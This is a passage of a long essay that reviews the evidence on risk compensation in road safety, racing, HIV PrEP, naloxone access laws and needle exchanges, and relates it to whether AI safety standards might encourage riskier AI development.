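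Han and colleagues then let teams commit to precautions before the race. The commitment counts only if both teams make it. If a team breaks it, its partner or an outside institution slows that team down as punishment. Teams that refuse to commit may do as they like. In the dilemma, careful teams that punish cheats come to dominate over much of the range. They take precautions with partners who have also committed and skip them with everyone else, so refusing gives a team no head start. At low risk, most teams stay out of the agreement and go fast, which in this model is the best result for all. Punishing every careless team there, even those that had promised nothing, would have suppressed useful work.

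The penalty has to be strong enough to deter cheating. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the offender, some teams commit and then cheat. Existing codes look weak on this point. The White House Accord sets no penalties, and California's fines are small for an industry that spends billions on computing power.

The result also may not hold for catastrophic risk, because in this game a disaster wipes out only the careless team's winnings. That is why carelessness can be best for all at a risk as high as 33%. If a disaster destroyed every team, carelessness would be best for all under fewer conditions, and agreement would be more valuable. Companies outside the agreement could also ruin those inside it, so the freedom to stay out, which does little harm in Han and colleagues' game, could be fatal.

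## Do people take more risks when they are better protected?

The models of Trammell and Gan rest on assumptions about how AI companies weigh danger against reward. Researchers have measured how people respond to better protection in several fields, and two of the best studied are driving and HIV prevention. They estimate the offset, which is the share of a safety gain that people lose by behaving more dangerously, so a safety measure with a 100% offset saves nobody.

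### Peltzman and the car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s the American government began requiring carmakers to protect people in crashes. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists the required features as seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the results in 1975. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". On his account, people took enough extra risk to cancel out the added protection. Many economists still call such risk compensation the Peltzman effect.

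The rules protected only people inside cars, so if drivers became more reckless, the extra deaths should appear among pedestrians and cyclists. Peltzman estimated how road deaths had varied with incomes, drinking and other factors before the rules, and used this to predict deaths in the years after them. Total deaths were about as high as predicted, but fewer people died inside cars than predicted and more died outside them.

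This method attributes to the rules any change after the mid-1960s that the equation left out. For example, motorcycles were becoming more popular in those years, and motorcyclists' deaths also count as deaths outside cars. National totals also can't show whether the drivers who hit pedestrians were in the newer, safer cars. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to the reliance on trends in published death figures and pointed out that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants. Peltzman's monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), published the same year as his paper, is more cautious. It describes the evidence as only "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking", which is a much weaker claim than a full offset.

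### Seat belt laws

A better test became possible when American states began to require drivers to wear seat belts. New York passed the first such law in December 1984, and by the end of 1997 every state except New Hampshire had one. Because states adopted these laws in different years, researchers could compare the change in deaths in states that had just adopted a law with the change in states that had not. This difference-in-differences design removes the effects of anything that changed across the whole country, such as safer cars, and of any fixed differences between states.

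Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), also had figures on how many people in each state wore belts, mostly from observers standing at intersections. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison between states makes belts appear to increase deaths. When Cohen and Einav ran that comparison, more belt use went with more deaths both inside and outside cars, and they think this explains why some earlier researchers had found a Peltzman effect. They then compared each state with itself over time and counted only the belt use that the laws had caused. In this analysis, a 1% rise in belt use cut deaths among car occupants by about 0.13% and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

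A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that the effect is zero, especially when only about 5,000 of the 40,000 people who died each year were outside cars. But even at the upper end of the margin of error, the extra deaths outside cars would offset only about a fifth of the lives that seat belts saved inside them.

In one version of their analysis, Cohen and Einav found that deaths outside cars were about 9% higher in states whose original law let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. They did not explain this result. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the work with 22 more years of data, and the increase was no longer statistically significant. They found that these strict laws reduced deaths among occupants by 5% to 9%. Most of their estimates for people outside cars were close to zero, but when they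 gave populous states more weight, a switch from a lenient law to a strict one was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions. More deaths outside cars could therefore still offset a small part of the reduction in occupant deaths, but not all of it.

In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell raises the objection that drivers may need years to notice they are safer and change their habits, so early studies would miss the response. If that had happened with seat belts, the benefit should have shrunk as drivers adjusted, but Anderson and colleagues found that it grew. Deaths among occupants fell by about 5% in the year a strict seat belt law took effect, and were more than 8% lower four or more years later.

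Counting harm to pedestrians misses recklessness that harms only people in the car. If a belted driver speeds into a tree, the extra risk-taking shows up only as a smaller benefit for occupants. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government expected 5,536. They attributed the gap to the government's method, which inferred belt use from people in fatal crashes, but risk compensation could explain part of it.

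Some researchers have looked at individual crashes instead. Traynor (1993), in *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited*, used accident reports and found signs that drivers become more aggressive and less attentive as conditions get safer. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, reject this kind of evidence. Police write reports only after a crash, so the data omit drivers who avoided one, and those may be the drivers a safety measure helped most. Maheshri and Winston have more confidence in comparisons of whole states, although these work only for policies that different places adopted at different times.

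### Racing drivers

Stock car racing comes closer to a controlled experiment. In NASCAR, the main American series, the cars are similar, the drivers are all highly skilled, and everyone has to use the same safety equipment. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found strong support for risk compensation among NASCAR drivers. The study examined 21 years of accident records, according to Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007). Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reported that a 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving.

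If a safer car reduces injuries per crash by 10%, but its drivers become more reckless and crash 2% more often, total injuries fall by about 8% instead of 10%. The recklessness offsets only about a fifth of the gain. Crashes would have to rise by about 11% to cancel it entirely. Sobel and Nesbit found that accidents increased as cars became safer, but not enough to produce more injuries.

Andrew Maness later studied 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and found a larger response. The blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014) puts the estimate at up to 3.8% more recklessness for a 10% improvement. By the same arithmetic, that is an offset of about a third. A new head restraint, softer barriers and a redesigned car together increased the number of wrecked vehicles by 3.6%.

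Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied the rule that required racing drivers to wear head-and-neck restraints. They found strong evidence of more accidents on the track and greater danger to spectators and pit crews, who got no protection from the restraints to offset the risk from the extra crashes.

Formula One is the clearest case of riskier behavior fully offsetting a safety gain. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* (2011) estimates that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer.

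*Unraveling the Peltzman Effect* (Grabiszewski and Horenstein, 2023) gives some reason to doubt the racing results. It used data from iRacing, an online racing simulator, and found an apparent Peltzman effect that disappeared after controlling for the type of driver, including skill. The studies of real racing might have made the same mistake if the mix of drivers changed as the cars improved. Sobel and Nesbit partly guarded against this by following five drivers through long careers, and those five also had more accidents as their cars became safer. A simulator is also a poor test of risk compensation because nobody can get hurt in one. Maheshri and Winston make the same criticism of all research in which the danger isn't real.

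### A pill and a placebo

Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is a drug that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. It became available in the United States in 2012 and is highly effective when taken as directed. Most early users were gay men, and doctors worried that these men would stop using condoms, which also protect against chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis.

The early trials seemed to show that this fear was misplaced. In the best known, iPrEx, published in 2010, Robert Grant and colleagues gave 2,499 men and transgender women in six countries either the drug or a placebo. Neither the participants nor the staff knew who was getting which. The group on the drug had 44% fewer HIV infections. Both groups reported fewer partners and more condom use than before, and the drug group took no more risks than the placebo group.

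However, a blinded trial is poorly suited to detecting risk compensation. People take more risks because they believe they are protected, and blinding is meant to make beliefs the same in both groups. Any effect of belief on behaviour is then the same in the drug and placebo groups, so comparing them does not reveal it. Participants also had good reason not to feel safe. Staff told them that they might be on a placebo and that nobody yet knew whether the drug worked, and advised them to use condoms. Julia Marcus and colleagues later grouped the participants by which pill they thought they were taking and still found no sign of riskier sex, but even those who thought they had the real drug did not know whether it worked.

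A blinded trial estimates r in the break-even sum, the cut in harm per unit of activity, and keeps the growth in activity out of the comparison. To find out what happens when people know they are safer, researchers have to tell them.

In the PROUD trial, Sheena McCormack and colleagues randomly assigned half of 544 men at 13 sexual health clinics in England to get PrEP immediately and the other half to get it a year later. The men knew which group they were in. During that year, three men in the immediate group caught HIV, against twenty in the delayed group, a reduction of 86%. This figure already includes the effect of any change in behaviour, so any extra risk-taking left most of the benefit intact.

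After a year, 21% of the men on PrEP reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners in the previous three months, compared with 12% of the men still waiting for it. Other sexually transmitted infections were slightly more common among the men on PrEP, at 57% against 50%, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for how often each man was tested. Riskier behavior offset at most a small part of PrEP's protection against HIV, but the trial could not rule out a modest increase in other infections.

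Belief also had a benefit. Many participants in iPrEx did not take their pills regularly, which is a large part of why the drug looked only half as effective there. The men in PROUD knew their pills were real and seem to have taken them more reliably. People who trust a safety measure may use it properly, as well as rely on it too much.

### After the trials

The evidence of a change in behaviour became stronger once PrEP was in ordinary use. In 2018, Michael Traeger and colleagues combined studies among gay men. Their main finding, according to Medical Xpress (2018), was that men who already had some sex without condoms reported having more of it, but not with more partners. The analysis tentatively linked PrEP to more infections overall, but rectal chlamydia was the only individual infection with a statistically significant increase.

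Men on PrEP also get tested much more often, and infections without symptoms are counted only if someone tests for them. Traeger and colleagues adjusted for this in an Australian study the following year. Among 1,378 men who had been tested before joining, diagnoses rose 41%, from 69.5 to 98.4 per 100 person-years. After adjustment for the number of tests, the increase was 12%, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That was still statistically significant, but more frequent testing accounted for most of the original increase.

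A Danish study suggests that even a real increase may not be due to the drug. aidsmap's *Danish study finds that STI rates in gay men increase* reports that people had more than twice as many infections diagnosed while on PrEP as they had some time before it, but they were also tested three or four times a year instead of about once every two years. The infection rate rose before people started PrEP and did not rise further afterwards. aidsmap quotes the researchers' explanation that "changes in sexual risk-taking lead people to PrEP". The seat belt data had the same problem, since people look for protection when they are in more danger. An earlier conference study covered by aidsmap (2017) found a similar rise in infections in the year before men started PrEP. The share who never used condoms grew somewhat once they were taking it, but stayed below 10%.

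Men who don't take PrEP may change their behaviour too. Martin Holt and colleagues surveyed gay men in Melbourne and Sydney as PrEP was spreading there, and found that consistent condom use with casual partners fell from 46% in 2013 to 31% in 2017. In *A pill that protects people from HIV* (2018), Holt is not much worried about men on the drug, because it works so well, but he is worried about men who are not on it and feel safer because their friends are. If condoms stop being the default, these men take a greater risk without any protection of their own. A trial that follows only the people who receive a drug would miss this normalization. Holt also notes that PrEP benefits non-users by protecting many of the men who would otherwise have been most likely to catch HIV, and calls the early results promising.

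An older HIV treatment may have had a much larger effect. The combination therapy known as HAART, introduced in the 1990s, made HIV far less deadly but did not stop people from catching it. Beheshti, Cunningham and Eilam estimate that there would have been 78% fewer syphilis cases without HAART. Some of the increase may not come from riskier behaviour, because HAART also kept alive many men who would otherwise have died, and they estimate that part too. Even so, a very successful treatment for one disease can apparently make another considerably more common.

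### When the offset is large

Nobody seriously doubts that people respond to danger. Trammell repeats a well-known thought experiment in which drivers would obviously slow down if every steering wheel had a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest. Studies differ on how strongly people respond, but there is a plausible explanation for much of the variation in their results.

People take more risks in response to a protection only if they know about it and believe in it. A racing driver puts on a head restraint before every race and has seen others walk away from crashes, while a motorist may never think about an energy-absorbing steering column. An AI company's staff know about its safety framework, and so do investors and politicians once the company publishes it. They can all respond to the promise of safety whether or not the safeguards work, so showing that a safeguard works in a laboratory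 does little to establish how much of its benefit will be offset by extra risk-taking.

For protection to make people take more risks, fear must also have been holding them back. The men who joined the PROUD trial were already at very high risk, and about nine in every hundred of those still waiting for PrEP caught HIV within a year. Many of them had little caution left to give up. Trammell uses heroin as an example of fear holding people back. Far fewer people use it than alcohol even though it is apparently more enjoyable, so its use would probably rise enormously if somebody made it as safe as alcohol. People still dispute whether fear restrains AI companies in this way.

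Risk compensation also depends on the reward for taking a risk. A motorist who speeds arrives a few minutes earlier, but a racing driver who goes slightly faster may win. Trammell thinks this largely explains why risk compensation seems to be greatest in NASCAR, lower in ordinary driving and lowest in flying. Competition adds to the pressure, because when every driver gets a better restraint, one who stays cautious loses places to those who don't. Frontier AI developers resemble racing drivers in both respects, since the leader can expect very large profits and each company watches its rivals closely. If they also hold back out of fear, the racing studies are a better guide to their behaviour than the seat belt studies, and suggest an offset of a fifth to a third, though Formula One shows it can reach 100%.

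The offset could be larger for AI companies than for racing drivers because of moral hazard. A driver who becomes reckless is still the person most likely to die, but an AI company would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe, and the public would suffer the rest. The spectators and pit crews in Pope and Tollison's study were likewise exposed to risks that the drivers took.

Protection as strong as PrEP's can leave people safer even if they take many more risks. If a drug cuts the risk of each encounter by 86%, people would need about seven times as many encounters to face the same total risk as before. None of the PrEP studies found an increase close to that.

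The traffic studies also don't measure whether better protection leads people to drive more, while critics of AI safety standards mostly fear that the standards will lead to more of the activity they govern. Cohen and Einav, like Anderson and colleagues, divided deaths by miles driven, so they could detect more reckless driving but not extra deaths from people driving more. NASCAR decides how many races to hold and how many cars may enter, so its drivers, too, can respond to a safer car only by driving it differently.

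## Did easier access to naloxone increase opioid use?

Traffic researchers could not tell whether better protection leads people to drive more. Researchers who study drug overdoses have tried to find out whether easier access to naloxone leads people to use more opioids, the group of drugs that includes heroin, fentanyl and many prescription painkillers. Opioids can slow breathing until it stops. Naloxone reverses an overdose by competing with opioids for the same receptors in the nervous system, which blocks their effects. It usually starts to work within two or three minutes. People who are overdosing can rarely give it to themselves, so somebody nearby has to have it ready.

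For decades American law made naloxone hard to get. Pharmacists could supply it only on a prescription, and only to the patient named on it, according to *Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone* (Peet, Powell and Pacula, 2024). States removed these barriers with naloxone access laws. Some laws let doctors prescribe naloxone to a drug user's friends or relatives. Others created standing orders, which let anyone get it from a pharmacy without a personal prescription, and others protected people from lawsuits and prosecution for giving it. New Mexico passed the first of these laws in 2001. Most states followed between 2013 and 2015, and by 2017 every state had a law of some kind.

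Supporters of easier access to naloxone expected fewer deaths. Opponents replied that people who felt safer would take more drugs, or stronger ones, and put off treatment. The number of deaths would stay the same if the increase in drug use caused as many deaths as naloxone prevented.

### Comparing states that changed with states that did not

Most of the evidence comes from difference-in-differences, the design Cohen and Einav used for seat belt laws. The naloxone dispute is largely about the design's weak points. The table illustrates them with opioid deaths per 100,000 people in two imaginary states.

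| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that passes a law | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| State that does not | 8 | 13 | +5 |

Deaths rose by four in the first state, which passed the law, and by five in the state without one. If the first state would otherwise have had the same increase as the second, it would have reached 15 deaths, so the law prevented one. The estimate is the difference between the two changes, 4 − 5 = −1. Looking only at the first state would have given an estimate of four added deaths.

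The calculation depends on the parallel-trends assumption that deaths in both states would have changed by the same amount if neither had passed a law. Nobody can check this directly, because the first state can't be observed without its law. Researchers can check whether deaths in the two states changed together in earlier years, but that pattern might not have continued. Suppose a stronger drug had just reached the first state, and deaths there would have reached 18 without the law. The law then prevented four deaths, though the estimate is still one death prevented. If there would have been 13 deaths without the law, the law added one.

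Another problem arises when states adopt a law at different times. Suppose two states would each have had ten deaths a year without a law, and a law prevents one death in its first year and three in its second, as more people learn about naloxone.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter (law from year 2) | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Late adopter (law from year 3) | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Between years 1 and 2, deaths fall by one in the early adopter and stay level in the late adopter, so comparing the two correctly shows that the law prevented one death. Between years 2 and 3, the late adopter passes its law and deaths there fall by one, but they fall by two in the early adopter, where the law's effect is still growing. If a researcher uses the early adopter as the comparison, the late adopter's law seems to have caused one extra death. The regression that economists long used for such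 data averages the two comparisons, so here it would estimate zero effect for a law that saved lives in both states. Newer methods avoid this by comparing each adopter only with places that have not yet passed the law.

### Fewer deaths or more drug use?

In *With a Little Help from My Friends*, Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019) were the first to estimate how naloxone access laws affected opioid deaths. Using death records from 1999 to 2014, they found that these deaths fell by 9% to 10% after a state adopted a law. The reduction seems to have come mainly from the few states that acted before 2011, well before fentanyl deaths began to rise rapidly. The result is therefore a poor guide to the effects of the laws that most states passed later.

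Rees and colleagues had circulated a first version of their paper in 2017. In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, the economists Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) reached a very different conclusion. They used monthly city and county data, mostly from 2010 to 2015, to study drug use and crime as well as deaths.

| Outcome in urban areas | Estimated change after an access law |
|---|---|
| Google searches for naloxone | +7% |
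| Google searches for drug rehab | −1.4% |
| Arrests for possessing opioids | +17% |
| Arrests for selling opioids | +27% |
| Opioid-related emergency room visits | +15% |
| Opioid-related thefts | +30% |
| Opioid-related deaths | No significant change |

Doleac and Mukherjee inferred that each use of opioids had become less deadly, but that people were using them more, or using stronger ones, so just as many died. Riskier behaviour that offset the whole benefit would be a far larger response than most of the research on driving or PrEP has found.

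The naloxone laws had no apparent effect on deaths from suicide, heart disease or car crashes, as one would expect if the method isolated naloxone's effect. Emergency visits had followed similar paths across states before the laws. Adding controls for other drug policies changed the estimates little.

However, the estimated effects were small or imprecise. The 30% rise in opioid-related theft amounted to about five extra thefts a year in a city of a million people, and total theft did not change significantly. The margin of error ran from about 2% to 29% more emergency visits, and from about 8% fewer deaths to 10% more. The data on deaths were therefore compatible with a benefit nearly as large as the one Rees and colleagues had found.

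The most alarming result was a 14% rise in opioid deaths in the Midwest. When the data ended, only four of the twelve Midwestern states had had a naloxone law for more than a year. When Doleac and Mukherjee left out Michigan, the estimate shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. In the Northeast, leaving out New York turned an apparent fall in deaths into a rise larger than the Midwest's. Because these estimates depend so much on single states, they are weak evidence of how the laws affected either region.

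Critics responded within weeks. In *The moral hazard of quantitative social science* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that he could not see the jump in Midwestern deaths in the paper's graph when he ignored the curves drawn through the data points. He was also wary of arguments in which a side effect outweighs the main effect, and wished the data were public, but he did not say the conclusions were wrong. The think tank R Street, in *Reviewed Work*, objected that the follow-up lasted at most twelve months, while the people most in need of a programme often hear about it much later.

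### People who survive can overdose again

Even if emergency visits did rise, riskier behaviour is only one possible reason. Another is the survival effect. People saved by naloxone can overdose again, which raises the number of overdoses even if nobody becomes more reckless.

Imagine 1,000 people who each overdose once a year. If 10% of overdoses are fatal, 900 people are left to overdose in the second year and 810 in the third. If naloxone cuts the fatal share to 5%, 950 are left in the second year and about 903 in the third. The third year then has 11% more overdoses than it would have had without naloxone, but total deaths over the three years fall from 271 to 143. Counting only hospital visits would therefore make the problem look worse with naloxone, even though fewer people were dying.

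Doleac and Mukherjee described this effect in their abstract and conceded later in the paper that they could not separate it from moral hazard. Their introduction still concluded that the moral hazard created by naloxone "is indeed a problem", which their estimates could not establish because they combined both effects.

But the survival effect is probably too small to explain a 15% rise. It depends on naloxone preventing deaths, and Doleac and Mukherjee found no fall in deaths. Even an 8% fall, at the edge of their margin of error, would mean about nine lives saved every three months in a state of six million people. They estimated 266 extra emergency visits in the same period. The survivors would have to return to hospital implausibly often to account for that many visits within a year or two.

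The number of emergency visits can also change because witnesses to overdoses behave differently. Someone who knows that paramedics carry naloxone may be more willing to call them, while someone who has just revived a friend at home may see no need. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledged both possibilities and cited a Baltimore survey in which, after naloxone training, fewer people said they would call an ambulance. Emergency visits are therefore an unreliable measure of drug use, even when hospitals count them correctly.

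### Laws passed because people were dying

*Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* (Lee, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a larger study, seemed to strengthen the case against the laws. It examined six kinds of drug policy, matching states that adopted a policy with states where deaths had previously followed a similar path. After a naloxone access law, quarterly overdose deaths were higher by an average of about 1,344 per 300 million people. Lee and colleagues suggested moral hazard as a possible reason.

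Their own figures fit another explanation at least as well. Deaths involving synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, rose by 1,338, almost as much as total overdose deaths did. Deaths involving cocaine rose by 558, although naloxone doesn't reverse cocaine overdoses. Some of these people had probably taken an opioid too, so the cocaine figure doesn't rule out an effect from naloxone access. But the spread of fentanyl through the drug supply could have produced both increases, regardless of the law on naloxone.

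Legislators tend to act when deaths are rising, which can distort the estimates. In the first invented state, deaths were heading from 10 to 18 because a stronger drug had arrived. Suppose its legislators respond by passing a law that prevents two deaths, so the state ends up with 16. Its deaths have risen by six, compared with five in the state without a law. Difference-in-differences then makes the law appear to have added one death, when it prevented two.

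Matching states on past deaths reduces this problem but cannot remove it. Two states may have had identical records until fentanyl reached one of them, and legislators there may know from the police or hospitals that deaths are about to rise. Doleac and Mukherjee's regional results have a similar weakness. The two researchers suggested that deaths did not rise in the West because the sticky black tar heroin sold there is hard to mix with fentanyl. If so, deaths would have grown faster in the Midwest than in the West even without naloxone laws.

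States also rarely changed one policy at a time. Rudolph, Gimbrone and colleagues (2021), in *When effects cannot be estimated*, found that 31% of states passed their naloxone law together with a Good Samaritan law, which gives some legal protection to people who seek help for an overdose. In 63% of states, the two laws passed within two years of each other. Good Samaritan laws could raise emergency visits by themselves, since they are meant to make people call for help. Doleac and Mukherjee controlled for these laws, but it is hard to separate the effects of two laws that are so often passed together.

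Rudolph and colleagues then estimated each state's chance of still having no access law in a given year, based on its circumstances, to see which states could serve as a comparison. By 2016 that chance was below 1% in over 40% of states, and by 2017 in all of them. Researchers can't learn from these data what would have happened if a state had never passed a law, because no comparable state went without one.

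Rudolph and colleagues therefore estimated that if every state had passed its law a year later, there would have been 1.51 more opioid deaths per 100,000 people aged 12 and over in 2018, with a margin of error from 0.16 fewer to 3.18 more. They presented this as a demonstration of the method and warned against treating it as the laws' true effect, partly because they had no measure of the fentanyl supply. Lee and colleagues studied nearly the same years and got a result in the opposite direction, so neither result should carry much weight alone.

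### The arrival of the nasal spray

All these studies treated naloxone laws as equivalent, regardless of when states passed them. Peet and colleagues pointed out that naloxone itself had changed. Until February 2016, pharmacies sold it mainly for injection, so a bystander had to draw the right dose into a syringe and inject all of it into the right part of the body. Narcan, a ready-to-use nasal spray, required no training.

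Peet and colleagues studied laws that let pharmacists supply naloxone without a prescription for a particular patient, using a newer method that can handle different adoption dates. Before Narcan nasal spray became available, these laws increased pharmacy dispensing by only 1.41 prescriptions per 100,000 residents. Afterward, the increase in the same states was 9.20. Opioid deaths did not change significantly after the early laws but fell once the spray was available. The death figures exclude deaths from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl, a large and growing share of the total.

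This helps to explain why Doleac and Mukherjee, whose data ended in December 2015, found no reduction in deaths. The laws they studied had not yet put much naloxone into people's hands, at least through pharmacies. This also makes their account of riskier behaviour harder to believe. If drug use rose by 15% while deaths stayed level, each use must have become about 13% less deadly. So few extra pharmacy prescriptions can hardly have achieved that, so most of the reduction in risk would have had to come from free kits given out by community groups. That may have happened in some cities. Baltimore's programme gave out about 500 kits a year between 2010 and 2014 and 9,339 in 2016, after Maryland changed its law. But Doleac and Mukherjee had no such figures for most of the country.

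The results on treatment also differ. Doleac and Mukherjee took the small drop in searches for drug rehab as a sign that users were less interested in stopping. Peet and colleagues found that in states that already had the laws, treatment episodes for opioid addiction rose after Narcan arrived. Some people who survive an overdose may then seek treatment.

A fall in deaths doesn't prove that nobody took more risks, however, because deaths would also fall if people used somewhat more drugs and naloxone saved enough of them. *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time* presents its findings on deaths as consistent with earlier research refuting moral hazard, but researchers have to measure drug use itself to find out whether it has grown.

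### Errors in the data

Doleac and Mukherjee dropped "moral hazard" from the title before a journal published the paper in 2022 as *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*. They still reported more emergency visits and more opioid-related theft, with "no net measurable reduction" in deaths. In the abstract, they no longer mentioned the Midwest, and they wrote that naloxone had a clear and important role in harm reduction.

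The economist Sergey Alexeev tried to reproduce these results and could not. In the 2026 paper *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, Alexeev reports that some of the law dates were wrong, that nobody could verify the origin of the Google search data, and that the method for calculating statistical significance was invalid. After correcting these problems, Alexeev found no increase in opioid-related emergency admissions.

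According to Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*, Alexeev found that Google did not provide search data as detailed as the paper required for a topic as rare as naloxone. In the police data, opioid-related thefts were close to zero in 2015, which did not match the published account. The hospital data lacked some quarters for fifteen states, and the data for ten states differed from what Doleac and Mukherjee had reported. Alexeev told the magazine that the corrected estimate was "a very precise zero".

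Alexeev's estimate comes from a triple-difference design, which generally means running a second difference-in-differences on something the law should not affect and subtracting the result from the first. If hospitals in adopting states were becoming busier for unrelated reasons, the second comparison should also show that increase. The design still needs a suitable comparison. The main result also concerns emergency admissions, so it can't establish whether the laws reduced deaths.

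Doleac and Mukherjee do not appear to have published a reply to Alexeev. One of them responded to Gelman's criticisms in 2018 but gave no details. Their 2018 paper partly addresses the problem of law dates. It tested different dates for five states where the right date was debatable, and the main results barely changed. That check does not address the missing hospital records or the search data that nobody else can obtain. Alexeev has published the data and code for the re-analysis, so other researchers can check it. For now, the claim that access laws raised emergency visits by 15% has very little support.

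### Following people who received naloxone

Studies of whole states have to infer behaviour from hospital and police records. In Melbourne, researchers had been interviewing people who inject drugs about once a year since 2008. *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023) used those interviews to compare how often 189 people injected before and after they learned to use naloxone and received a supply to take home.

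When Colledge-Frisby and colleagues compared each participant's answers before and after naloxone training, they found no statistically significant change in how often people injected drugs. Injecting was 4% higher after training, or 9% lower once they adjusted for changes in income, housing, drug treatment and other circumstances. The raw averages rose more, from 10.0 injections a week in interviews before the training to 12.9 afterwards. But each person had only one interview after training and usually several before it, so people with many earlier interviews counted more heavily in the first average. After training, participants were also no more likely to use drugs alone, which is especially dangerous because nobody is there to give naloxone.

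The margin of error for the adjusted figure ran from 31% less injecting to 20% more, so injecting could have increased modestly. But even a 20% increase would cancel the benefit only if naloxone reduced the risk of each injection by less than about 17%. Participants reported their own behaviour, and those who signed up for training may have been unusually concerned about safety. The study also followed only people who already injected drugs, so it couldn't detect anyone who started because heroin seemed safer.

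Part of the explanation may be that naloxone is unpleasant to receive. It abruptly ends the drug's effect and can cause withdrawal, so people who use opioids are often reluctant to give it. It is also mostly used to save someone else. Carrying naloxone doesn't make a person safer when using drugs alone, whereas a seat belt protects a driver on every journey.

*Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* (Fischer, Asher and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 studies of programmes that trained people to give naloxone. The studies recorded the outcomes of 10,328 uses. Of those treated, 98.3% survived in programmes for people who use drugs, 95.0% in programmes for families and other community members, and 92.4% in programmes for police. Five studies published after fentanyl had become common gave similar results.

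These figures do not show how many of the survivors would have died without naloxone, because the studies had no comparison group and many overdoses are not fatal. If 5% would have died, naloxone cut the risk by about two-thirds, and overdoses would have to nearly triple to cancel the benefit. Follow-up was also poor. In programmes that waited for participants to come back, typically only about a tenth did, and people whose friend had died may have been less willing to return. Fischer and colleagues measured survival after naloxone, not whether people took more risks because they had it.

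### How long the errors lasted

Doleac and Mukherjee's 2018 paper reached a large audience long before anyone had reproduced its results. The Atlantic, the Washington Post and CNN all covered it, and people have downloaded it more than 14,000 times from one research site alone. Doleac told CNN (2018) that "the number of uses increases enough that the same number of people are dying". She was describing behaviour, and listeners would not have learned from her statement that the estimates also included the survival effect. Reason's *Does the 'Moral Hazard' of Lifesaving Naloxone Justify Making It Hard* reported that the paper lent empirical support to the argument of Paul LePage, then governor of Maine, that naloxone encourages risky behaviour.

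Doleac and Mukherjee described the survival effect in their paper, so a careful reader could have noticed it the day the paper appeared. The fragile Midwestern figure was in the abstract in 2018 and was gone by the August 2021 revision. But Lee and colleagues had already repeated it that February and cited the same paper in support of their moral hazard explanation. Researchers also kept comparing laws from before and after 2016 without accounting for the nasal spray, until Peet and colleagues separated the two periods in November 2024.

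The faults in the data went uncorrected the longest. Gelman asked for the data in March 2018, but Alexeev's re-analysis did not appear online until March 2025. During those seven years, anyone arguing that naloxone encouraged drug use could cite the emergency room figures, which appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2022. The original finding is still cited. *Do Drug Consumption Rooms Reduce Drug-Related Hospitalizations?* (2026), a Swiss study, reports it alongside the newer result that access to naloxone does not increase emergency admissions.

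## Do needle exchanges and supervised consumption sites normalize drug use?

The Melbourne interviews could not have identified anyone who tried heroin for the first time because naloxone made it seem less frightening. This would be normalization, which, unlike risk compensation, can affect people who only know that a service exists. A teenager who walks past an official service for drug users might conclude that injecting is a manageable habit, and a voter might conclude that the police should leave it alone.

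Needle exchanges give out sterile syringes, and supervised consumption sites let people take drugs they have bought elsewhere while trained staff watch for overdoses. Opponents have long accused both services of normalizing drug use. Interviews with clients will mostly miss any such effect, so researchers have to look for it among people who have only just started using drugs, in public attitudes, and in the decisions of police and politicians.

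### Early evaluations of needle exchanges

For years, American researchers had little chance to test whether the opponents were right. Opponents added a clause to a 1988 funding bill that barred federal money for exchanges until the health secretary found them "safe and effective" (Des Jarlais, 2017, *Harm reduction in the USA*). The federal government, by far the largest funder of HIV prevention research, also refused to pay for studies of exchanges. With so few programmes to study and so little money to study them, the lack of evidence of harm was almost no evidence that exchanges were harmless.

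Private foundations paid for some of the first evaluations. In Tacoma, people who used the exchange took fewer risks with needles and caught less hepatitis B than people who did not. In New Haven, researchers tested returned syringes and found HIV antibodies in fewer of them over time. *Reductions in high-risk drug use behaviors among participants* (1997) followed 221 clients of Baltimore's exchange for six months, and they reported less risky injecting. These were sensible ways to test whether exchanges prevent infection, but the Baltimore clients all injected already, so their answers can't show whether anyone else in the city started.

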